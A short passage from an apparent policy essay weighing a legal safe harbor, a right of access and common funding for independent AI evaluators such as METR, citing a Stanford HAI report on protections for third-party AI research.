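A legal safe harbor for researchers who test models in good faith would be a more modest step. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) favors this and finds that no major developer offered them comprehensive protection. A safe harbor would let outsiders check released products with less fear of retaliation from the company, but it wouldn't give them access to a model before release.

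Of these proposals, a right of access would probably do the most for evaluators like METR, which have donors but can't get a company's internal data elsewhere. Common funding would help smaller evaluators that depend on fees. Neither would end private contact, because an assigned evaluator with guaranteed access would still have to ask the developer's engineers why a filter wasn't responding.
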